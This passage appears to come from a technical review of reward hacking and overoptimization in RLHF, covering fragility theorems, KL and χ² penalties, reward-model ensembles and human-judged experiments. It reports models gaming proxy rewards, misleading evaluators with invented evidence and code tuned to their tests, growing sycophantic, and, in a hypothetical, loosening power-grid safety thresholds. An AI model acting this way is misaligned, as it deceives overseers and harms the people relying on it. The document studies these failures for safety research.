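- As k rises, the average of the target value never falls.
- As k grows without limit, the average approaches the highest value available, and nearly all the probability moves to states close to that value.

An agent's value function is catastrophic if every optimizer that targets it, from every starting distribution, eventually drives average human value to its lowest possible level. A weaker version requires only that human value end up at or below a chosen level η.

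The paper's first test applies to a world with finitely many states. Training guarantees that the agent and humans assign different values to at most a fraction β of the states. In the example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People want both trains to go straight, because if one turns it causes a delay, and if both turn they crash. The agent agrees with people about the value of every state except the crash, which it rates highest.

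One optimizer that fits the definition multiplies each state's probability by e^(k × agent's value) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The best policy under a KL penalty reweights responses in the same way, with k equal to the inverse of the penalty's strength. Suppose crashes start with a probability of 1% and the other three states are equally likely. The table shows each state's probability as k increases.

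| State | Human value | Agent's value | k = 0 | k = 10 | k = 30 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 33% | 82% | 62% | 0.1% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 33% | 11% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 33% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1% | 7% | 38% | 99.9% |
| Average human value | | | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.001 |

Average human value rises and then falls, as average quality did in Gans's example with three responses.

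The agent disagrees with people about one state in four, so it passes any test that allows β = 1/4. The general theorem is that if people rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic value function can pass the test whenever β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. Any smaller β permits no disagreement. Twenty switches have just over a million settings, so a catastrophic value function could pass even a test that allows one disagreement in a million.

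The result is milder if people give some states a perfect score of 1. A catastrophic agent must then underrate all of those states as well as overrate the worst one, so it has to disagree with people more often. But an agent that gives a crash and a perfect state the same top score does not count as catastrophic, because some optimizers would choose the perfect state, even though others would choose the crash.

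In the second test, the world has n continuous dimensions, such as the positions of atoms, and values vary continuously between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the agent's values differ from human values by more than a tolerance α in less than a fraction β of sampled states. Cross and colleagues prove that at least one catastrophic value function always passes, however small α and β are. To construct one, they start from human values, compress the extremes slightly and add a spike that rises to 1 at the worst state. They also add a dip to 0 elsewhere so that the agent's values span the required range. A thin enough spike almost never appears in a sample, but the agent's value reaches its maximum only there.

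The proof works because the sampling distribution is spread over a continuum, so a sample will almost certainly miss a small enough region, and because values can change as steeply as necessary. Even if steepness is limited, a large change in value can fit in a very small region. For example, if values in a 100-dimensional world can change by at most 0.1 over a distance of 0.01, a spike from 0 to 1 still fits inside a ball of radius 0.1, which takes up less than 10^−139 of the world.

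A limit on the largest error would exclude the spike, because the agent would be wrong by 1 at its tip. The Dovetail researchers accept that such a limit rules out the worst cases, but they doubt that anyone could enforce it. A change in one tiny region can raise the largest error from small to huge, so a developer would have to know that the values are right everywhere.

### Features left out and features given the wrong weight

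Most of Yudkowsky's examples leave out an entire human value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of his claim for such omissions. In its model, people care about a list of attributes of the world, and a robot optimizes a proxy that includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could reduce one further and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy rewards.

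Reaching that minimum is not always a disaster. In the paper's example, a website recommends content, and its overall value is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best choice sets each to 5, for a total of 20. Suppose no quantity can fall below zero and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The optimizer then sets those two to about 7.1 and the others to 0, for a total of about 14.1, or 71% of the achievable value.

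The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which human utility falls below any chosen level. First, increasing any attribute far enough must make the world either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each further gain is worth less or is harder to achieve. Second, at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to become bad enough. The second condition matters a lot in the fragility dispute because it requires that the omitted attribute can get far worse than it is now.

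Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that human utility can keep rising if people regularly replace the proxy with one that covers what currently matters most. This result requires that the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. It resembles Grace's suggestion that the outcome depends on whether correction can keep up with AI's influence.

Cross and colleagues' third test rules out omissions by requiring the agent to value every attribute that people value. More of any attribute is always better, but the agent may trade attributes off differently than people do. It will therefore take any opportunity to improve one attribute without worsening another. The states where no such improvement is possible form the Pareto frontier. If the set of possible states is bounded, an agent that drives human value to η or below can pass the test exactly when some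 state on the frontier is worth η or less to people. In their restaurant example, an agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction may maximize meals and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

The amount of harm depends on how wrong the weights are. Suppose people value 2*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are attributes whose squares sum to at most 1. An agent that maximizes *a* + 2*b* achieves 80% of the best possible human value. The worst state on the frontier, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, achieves 45%, but only an agent that puts almost no weight on *a* would choose it. The theorem covers such agents because the test does not limit the errors in the weights. Cross and colleagues add that driving human value to its absolute minimum requires an unusual range of possible states.

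### Ruling out every wrong ranking

A developer might instead look for a proxy that never ranks two policies the wrong way round. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward. A proxy that omits the kitchen is still unhackable as long as the robot either cleans each room or leaves it uncleaned. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

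Very few proxies remain unhackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy has a 50% chance of cleaning the attic and another always cleans the kitchen. The second policy is worth twice as much, but the proxy that omits only the kitchen scores the first one higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy can mix actions in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum over how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If two such sums have different relative weights, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

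Skalse and colleagues found that for any finite set of policies, there are unhackable proxies whose ranking differs from that of the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding a condition that excludes a degenerate case. It also proves that an agent with the right reward but a slightly wrong model of the world faces a similar problem, because using the model to rank policies will almost always put some pair in the wrong order.

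The impossibility result depends on counting every wrong ranking, however trivial. If the proxy assigns cleaning the kitchen a reward of 1.001 instead of 1, it ranks a 99.95% chance of cleaning the kitchen above certainly cleaning the attic. That makes the proxy hackable, but choosing the former loses only 0.0005 of true reward. The theorem shows that perfect agreement is nearly unattainable, which Grace could accept. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and leave open whether hackable proxies are approximately safe, or safe under limited optimization.

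### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell an AI about human preferences to make unlimited optimization safe. They consider objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the AI brings them about. In one example, an AI maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and risks a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent AI would be unlikely to do so much damage.

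The theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain:

information ≥ (1/p) · D(v, w)

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The safety threshold v is the lowest acceptable average reward. The reward w is roughly what an agent would get by optimizing an objective unrelated to human preferences, plus a margin for variation. D(v, w) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and w.

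With v = 0.5 and w = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If the most attainable outcome is possible only once in a billion cases, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A human comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least that many comparisons, nearly 8,000 times as many as in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset. But the text a language model trains on also contains information about human preferences, which would count towards the total.

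The factor 1/p arises because any single good outcome will probably turn out to be impossible, so the proxy must identify enough good outcomes for at least one to be available. This reasoning assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes with the same reward, where p becomes the chance of reaching a cluster. They argue that clustering helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

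That argument is weaker for broad clusters. The cluster "the patient recovers" covers an enormous number of detailed outcomes, and a capable doctor can often reach at least one of them. If the most attainable cluster were available half the time, the minimum in the example would fall from 2.3 billion bits to fewer than five. A minimum that low would not show that a proxy was safe, but the argument would no longer be a reason to think it was dangerous.

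### From a possible proxy to a likely one

Cross and colleagues stress that their theorems show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They describe their spiked proxy as unnatural and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Someone who doubts that values are fragile can build on this by pointing to inductive bias, a learning algorithm's tendency to fit some patterns rather than others. Neural networks tend to favour simple patterns, so "avoid crashes, except in one exact arrangement of trains" would be a strange rule for one to learn from examples of good railway management.

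Turning this reply into a guarantee would require a probability for each proxy that training might produce. One natural choice gives more probability to functions that short computer programs can express. But program length depends on the programming language, and Cross and colleagues point out that the choice of language can make any particular function as probable or improbable as one likes. The probabilities therefore have to come from facts about real training methods.

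The counter-reply is that one serious mistake in a proxy is enough to cause harm, because optimization searches for such mistakes. Suppose there are a trillion bad outcomes, and each independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring higher than every good outcome. About 1,000 of them would then do so. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss these errors, but an unlimited optimizer would choose one. If most ways of arranging the world are nearly worthless, as Marklund and colleagues assume, an overrated outcome picked at random would be bad enough, even if it were not the worst possible.

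However, this calculation treats every outcome as a separate chance to make a mistake. Suppose instead that the trillion outcomes fall into 1,000 types, and the model judges each type either entirely correctly or entirely wrongly. With the same one-in-a-billion error rate per type, the chance of any serious mistake is only about one in a million. Whether the existence of a catastrophic proxy implies that learned values are fragile therefore depends on how many separate ways a trained model can be wrong, and these theorems don't establish that number.

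Reward-model experiments support part of each reply. Optimization found errors that ordinary testing had missed, and gold reward fell as a result. But many of the errors researchers identified affected whole styles of response, such as padded answers and repeated templates. Errors this broad are easier to detect and correct than an isolated spike.

An isolated spike may also be hard for an optimizer to find. A policy that started uniformly spread over the world would need to move at least 321 nats to concentrate on the spike in 100 dimensions, further than any of Wang and colleagues' policies moved. A policy trained by reinforcement learning also learns only from the responses it samples, and the low scores around a narrow spike don't push it closer. It is more likely to exploit errors it can reach through a series of small changes that each raise the score.

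## What regularization does and does not prevent

The theorems about catastrophic proxies assume unlimited optimization. Someone who thinks approximate values are safe can accept them all and reply that developers need not optimize without limit. Whether modest restraint keeps an approximate reward safe depends on what "safe" means. It could mean any of three things:

- The optimized policy is no worse on average than the reference policy.
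- It is close to the best policy that the same amount of optimization could produce with the true reward.
- It is free of rare but severe failures.

### The KL penalty and its solution

The most common restraint is a penalty on KL divergence from the reference policy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, in which the policy π maximizes

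average of r(y) over responses from π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the proxy reward and β is the strength of the penalty. To solve it for one prompt, let Z be the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Rearranging this gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

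The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference policy reweighted by e^(r/β).

The weights depend only on proxy reward, so two responses with the same proxy reward become more common by the same factor, even if one is excellent and the other dangerous. Suppose a user asks about an obscure law, and the reference policy usually answers vaguely, sometimes answers carefully, and one time in a thousand invents convincing details. If the careful and invented answers get the same proxy reward, regularized optimization makes both more common by the same factor.

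| Response | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Reference policy | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | 0 | 90% | 53.4% | 9.7% |
| Careful | 1 | 1 | 9.9% | 43.4% | 58.2% |
| Invented | 2 | −5 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 32.1% |
| Average gold reward | | | 0.09 | 0.27 | −1.02 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | | 0 | 0.47 | 2.67 |

With β = 0.5, average gold reward almost triples, so the policy is safe in the sense that it is no worse than the reference policy. Optimizing directly for gold reward would reach 0.48 at the same divergence, so optimizing the proxy achieves a little under half of the possible gain. Invented answers also become 32 times as common. Halving the penalty makes the policy far worse than the reference policy, although its average proxy reward more than doubles.

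### Why a penalty resembles early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, and found no measurable change in gold reward at a given divergence. A stronger penalty only made gold reward settle earlier, an effect they compare to early stopping. It did increase proxy reward at a given divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. The objective gives no reason to expect otherwise, since it favors more proxy reward per nat of divergence and does not include gold reward.

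Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the policy's movement away from the reference policy. This indirect effect seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

A strong enough penalty can prevent a decline in gold reward, but it may also leave the final reward much lower. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, optimized policies against single reward models trained on noisy labels. They eliminated overoptimization only by raising the penalty to 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold reward.

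If a penalty works like early stopping, the developer still has to know when to stop. To find the peak, the developer needs some measurement of gold reward, which in practice means asking people. Comparing outputs from ten checkpoints, with 2,500 comparisons each, would take 25,000 human judgements. A large developer could afford that, and the fitted curves are flat enough near the peak that a rough estimate of its location would be enough. But the developer might have to repeat the measurements whenever the reward model or the training settings changed.

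### Stopping before a decline is possible

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) devised a stopping rule that requires an upper bound on the proxy's error but no gold reward. They study agents that move between a finite number of states. An agent's occupancy measure records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The agent's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each weighted by the reward for that action in that state. A reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and the proxy's error is the angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction.

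At first, training can move the policy straight along the proxy's direction, which also increases true reward if θ is below 90°. Eventually the policy reaches a boundary, for example because it already never takes some action, and then it has to follow that boundary.

Suppose the policy's new path makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, and the true reward's direction is at most θ from the proxy's. Proxy reward then rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. True reward is certain to rise only if φ + θ is less than 90°, which means cos φ must be greater than sin θ. The rule therefore stops training when the rate at which proxy reward rises falls to sin θ times its maximum, which is about 17% of the maximum if θ is 10° and 50% if θ is 30°.

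Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They generated proxies by blending the true reward with a random one in varying proportions, which produced 30,400 data points. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and never fell with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

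The 19.3% figure counts against a very general claim of fragility, because most of these flawed proxies caused no decline even under the strongest optimization. But such small environments contain few unusual states where a serious error could go unnoticed, and a policy can avoid a decline and still fall far short of the best possible reward.

The guarantee also depends on knowing θ. If the true angle is larger than the developer assumed, the policy may do as badly as one trained without the rule. The angle depends on every action in every state, including states that nobody has evaluated, so a developer cannot put an upper bound on θ without also bounding the proxy's error on unfamiliar behaviour.

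### Penalizing changes in where a policy goes

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues start from the correlation r between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, which is easier to estimate. They define reward hacking as optimizing a correlated proxy and ending with less true reward than the reference policy had. A policy that avoids reward hacking is therefore safe in the sense that it does no worse than the reference policy.

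One regularization penalty uses χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. Both depend on the ratio π/π_ref, the probability of a behaviour under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. The χ² penalty is therefore much larger when the new policy makes common a behaviour that was very rare under the reference policy.

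A short calculation explains why this helps. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1−r²) times an error, where the error has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. No policy can raise the average of a quantity with variance 1 by more than √χ², so

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √(1−r²) · √χ²] / r

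*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the corresponding penalty strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1−r²), where r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward. The penalty strength is zero when the correlation is perfect and increases as the correlation weakens.

The same bound applies to best-of-n, where χ² is (n−1)²/(2n−1). The table gives gains in standard deviations, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between proxy and true reward and normally distributed proxy scores. The last column shows the true gain if proxy and true reward are jointly normal.

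| Samples | Proxy gain | √χ² | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 5.59 | None | 1.9 |

The guarantee holds only up to about 20 samples, or two nats, because it must cover the most harmful error compatible with a correlation of 0.8. A developer who accepted only provable improvement would have to stop optimizing long before most of the measured peaks.

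For an agent that acts over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to state occupancy, meaning how often the agent is in each situation, rather than to its individual choices. Suppose a driver takes one different turn, then drives as usual and ends up in a different town. A penalty on individual choices would be small because only one choice changed, but a penalty on occupancy would be much larger. When a chatbot gives a single response, that response is its whole course of action, so the two penalties are equivalent.

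The team estimates the divergence with a second network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. In every benchmark environment tested, penalizing divergence in occupancy led to better true reward than penalizing divergence in individual actions. The χ² penalty often achieved higher true reward than KL and was less sensitive to the choice of penalty strength.

### Combining several reward models

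A developer can also train several reward models and distrust responses they disagree on. Suppose five models score an honest answer 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, and score an invented one 5.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The invented answer has the higher average, 1.16 against 1.04, because one model badly overrates it. Using the lowest score instead puts the honest answer ahead, 0.9 against 0.1. Subtracting half the variance from the average also puts it ahead, 1.03 against −0.69.

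Coste and colleagues tested all three ways of combining scores. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. In some experiments they also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

With best-of-n sampling, using the ensemble's lowest score or a variance penalty prevented overoptimization up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats. Final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Simple averaging still led to overoptimization with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it on its own. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, prevented it without a notable loss of gold reward.

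These results suggest that modest regularization works much better when the proxy also accounts for uncertainty in its scores. But if all five models overrate the same response, no way of combining their scores will help. If each model had a 10% chance of overrating a response, all five would overrate it once in 100,000 cases if their errors were independent, but once in ten if they shared every error.

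Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how much reward models share their errors. They pretrained five language models of each size from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The models' accuracy on ordinary held-out data was nearly identical, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time on summarization and dialogue.

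Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models resisted exploitation better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, the type Coste and colleagues used. Both did better than single reward models, but neither eliminated exploitation. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers, all habits that every member of the ensemble rewarded.

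The two teams may disagree partly because of their data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human comparisons, from which every reward model can learn the same misleading pattern. Coste and colleagues used labels from the gold model, so any bias in those labels also counted as part of the true reward. In Wang and colleagues' later study of rent, a policy trained on the lower score of two reward models from different families did worse than one trained on a single proxy, beating the starting model in 61.4% of comparisons rather than 66.6%. That ensemble had only two members, and the result rests on two runs.

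### The cost of pessimism

Choosing the response with the highest worst-case score is a form of pessimism, because it treats uncertainty as a reason to expect a low reward. Karwowski and colleagues propose another version, which considers every possible true reward function within θ of the proxy and finds the policy with the highest worst-case reward. Unlike their stopping rule, this method can choose any policy, including ones that ordinary training would never pass through.

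Pessimism also penalizes good responses that are unfamiliar. If four reward models give an original proof a high score and the fifth gives it a low one because it is unfamiliar, taking the lowest score penalizes the proof. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score did worse overall than using the median, the average or the average minus the standard deviation. They also point out that a policy should move away from the reference policy when there is good reason to expect an improvement. Pessimism may therefore increase confidence that a policy is no worse than the starting policy, but leave it further from the best attainable one.

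### Changing the reward during training

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model after every policy update. Their reward model reads both the response and the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing the text. They found that these hidden states are related to human preferences. To limit computation, they retrain only the final scoring layer and the part that combines the hidden states with the information from the response.

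Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this method raised win rates by 5.2% to 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers, and by 6.3% on summarization. Corrected for answer length, the AlpacaEval 2 gains were 2.9% to 6.1%. However, the method collects no new human judgements. For each prompt, it treats the reward model's highest-scoring response as the better one and the lowest-scoring response as the worse one. If the top response exploits an error in the reward model, the update can reinforce that error.

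Rubric dropout leaves a random subset of the criteria out of the reward at each step. In Yang and colleagues' experiment on scientific questions, dropping about half the criteria reduced the fall in the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score from 21.5 percentage points to 16.4.

Audits add information about gold reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward for a random share of training responses and penalized the policy for proxy reward that gold reward did not support. Auditing 20% of responses raised the win rate from 66.6% to 71.4%, about half of the improvement from training entirely on gold reward. Auditing 2% with penalties ten times as large gave a win rate of only 67.2%.

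### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Gao and colleagues derive their prediction about retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons from their formula for reinforcement learning. One round that covers a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, produces a gold reward of d(α − β log d). Here β is the constant from their fitted curve, not the strength of a KL penalty.

Now divide the same distance into k rounds of d/k. Each produces (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and adding them together gives

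d(α − β log d + β log k)

The predicted benefit is therefore βd log k. If α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, a single round gives a gold reward of about 1.8, and splitting it into four rounds would add about 2.5.

The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances and gains are additive. Even if these assumptions are true, the calculation cannot hold for very large k, because the benefit would grow without limit. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when each round covers too short a distance.

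Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, collecting comparisons on 1,000 instructions per round. In the first round, gold reward fell below its starting level once divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence if each round restarted from the original policy. Some overoptimization remained, and most methods improved little after the third round.

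The diminishing returns are consistent with the prediction, since log k rises by 0.69 with the second round, 0.41 with the third and 0.29 with the fourth. But Wolf and colleagues did not fit the formula to their results, and their best method trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far, so some of its gain came from more data. Reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions still did much better than those from the first round, so fresh data also helped without an increase in quantity.

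The prediction assumes that distances add up, which describes a policy that starts each round where the last one ended. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, that approach did worst. Its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, and the team concluded that overoptimized policies are hard to repair. Grace suggests that people could correct an AI's values as its influence grows. This is more convincing if they can start again from an earlier version than if they have to repair one that has already learned to exploit its reward.

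### Average safety and rare failures

There is fairly good evidence that modest restraint leaves a policy no worse on average than it started. Gold reward usually rises before it falls, ensembles and fresh comparisons delay or reduce the decline, and proofs cover cases where the developer can limit the proxy's error. Those proofs apply to much less optimization than developers normally use, so confidence in ordinary training rests mainly on experiments.

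The evidence that these policies are near the best attainable is weaker. Wang and colleagues' best pairing of policy and proxy achieved about two-thirds of the gain from direct optimization, and Karwowski and colleagues' guaranteed method lost as much as 44% of the reward. These losses are too large to call the policies near-optimal, but they are far smaller than the near-total loss of value that Yudkowsky predicts under strong optimization.

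The claim that regularization prevents rare severe failures has the least support. A limit on KL divergence does little to prevent them, as the following calculation shows for a failure that the reference policy produces once in a million responses.

| Limit on KL divergence (nats) | Highest failure rate the limit allows |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 76% |

These are the worst cases the limits permit, and training may never come close to them. The worst case also depends on the type of limit. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats, and a KL limit of that size would allow the failure in 27% of responses. A χ² limit equal to the χ² divergence of best-of-64 would allow it in about 0.6%. With best-of-64 itself, the rate would stay below 0.01%, because it cannot make any response more than 64 times as likely.

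Experiments that report average gold reward can easily miss such failures. Wolf and colleagues evaluated their policies on 2,000 instructions. If a severe failure never appeared in 2,000 independent responses, its true rate could still be about 0.15%, or 1,500 failures per million questions.

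## Results when people or checked answers are the standard

In most of the experiments described so far, a model supplied the gold reward. Experimenters can instead ask people to judge the responses, or use tasks whose answers someone has already checked. People are slow and make mistakes, and many tasks have no checkable answer, but neither standard depends on another reward model's scores.

### Human judges of optimized summaries

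In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Human labelers compared each policy's summaries with those Reddit users had written of their own posts. Quality, as the labelers judged it, rose and then fell as the policies were optimized further. One of the over-optimized policies had moved about 250 nats from the starting model.

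The team's final policies stopped at 14 and 18 nats and used a reward model trained on more data. Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on demonstrations. They preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length. These human judgments are direct evidence that restrained optimization against an imperfect reward model can improve a policy.

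Two other results from 2020 agree with the later experiments that used gold models. At the same average proxy reward, labelers rated summaries from reinforcement learning and best-of-n about equally, although reinforcement learning had used more KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found a similar result when a gold model scored the outputs. The 2020 team also used best-of-n to select for ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by the word sequences it shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner and much lower with ROUGE than with the learned reward models, so a better proxy also gave a larger gain and a later peak when people judged the summaries.

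However, a summary of fewer than 48 tokens is easy to judge because a labeler can read the whole post and check the summary against it. Many tasks people want AI to do are much harder to check.

### When approval rises and correctness does not

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, chose two tasks where they could compare human approval with correctness. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Several people with no time limit had determined the correct answers to the reading questions, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined whether a program worked.

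The team trained the reading model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This reward imitated the evaluators, who mostly relied on simple tests of their own. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between one evaluator's verdicts and another's.

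The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers to 250 questions per task, without telling them whether an answer came from the model before or after its training. The evaluators had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
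|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot come from a change in which questions it failed.

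After training, the reading model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. For one problem, its program passed every test the evaluators tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program written before training.

Evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so lack of effort does not explain their errors. Reinforcement learning by itself does not explain them either, because when Wen and colleagues used correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

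Time pressure probably made the effect larger. A passage of about 5,000 tokens normally takes roughly 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to skim it. The study also compares models only before and after training, so it cannot locate a peak. But all three runs would have looked like successes if human approval had been the gold reward, whereas they would have shown a plateau if it had been correctness. Rising human approval is therefore weak evidence of improvement on tasks that people find hard to check.

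### When the raters are the source of the error

More data should reduce a reward model's mistakes about what raters prefer, but it cannot correct a preference that the raters really have. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study one such preference, for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. They ask when optimization makes sycophancy more common.

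Their analysis uses the same reweighting by e^(r/β) that solves the objective with a KL penalty of strength β. Let p be the share of the reference policy's responses that agree with the user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over those responses, and m₀ the average over responses that correct the user. After optimization, the share that agrees is

p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Under weak optimization, this means agreeing responses have a higher average reward. The table shows what happens if every agreeing response scores 0.5 more than every correction.

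| Penalty strength β | Agreement, starting at 30% | Agreement, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification almost disappears if the reference policy already gives nearly the same verdict every time. The last column shows that this protection fails under strong enough optimization.

They also trace the difference in reward to the raters. With unlimited data and a reward model that can match people's choices exactly, the Bradley–Terry model gives agreeing responses a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of people choosing agreement over correction is positive. The type of response people choose more often can therefore get the lower average reward. For example, if people choose agreement 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the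 time in the tenth because the user's error is dangerous, agreement wins about 54% of the time overall. The average log-odds is still −0.09, so corrections get the higher average reward.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the team took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As n increased, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

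So for most of these questions, optimization pushed towards the truth. But the overall effect depends on which prompts users send and how strongly the reward favours each side. Over the whole set, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its starting model. The gaps may also be different for ordinary responses, because the team explicitly told the model to agree or disagree.

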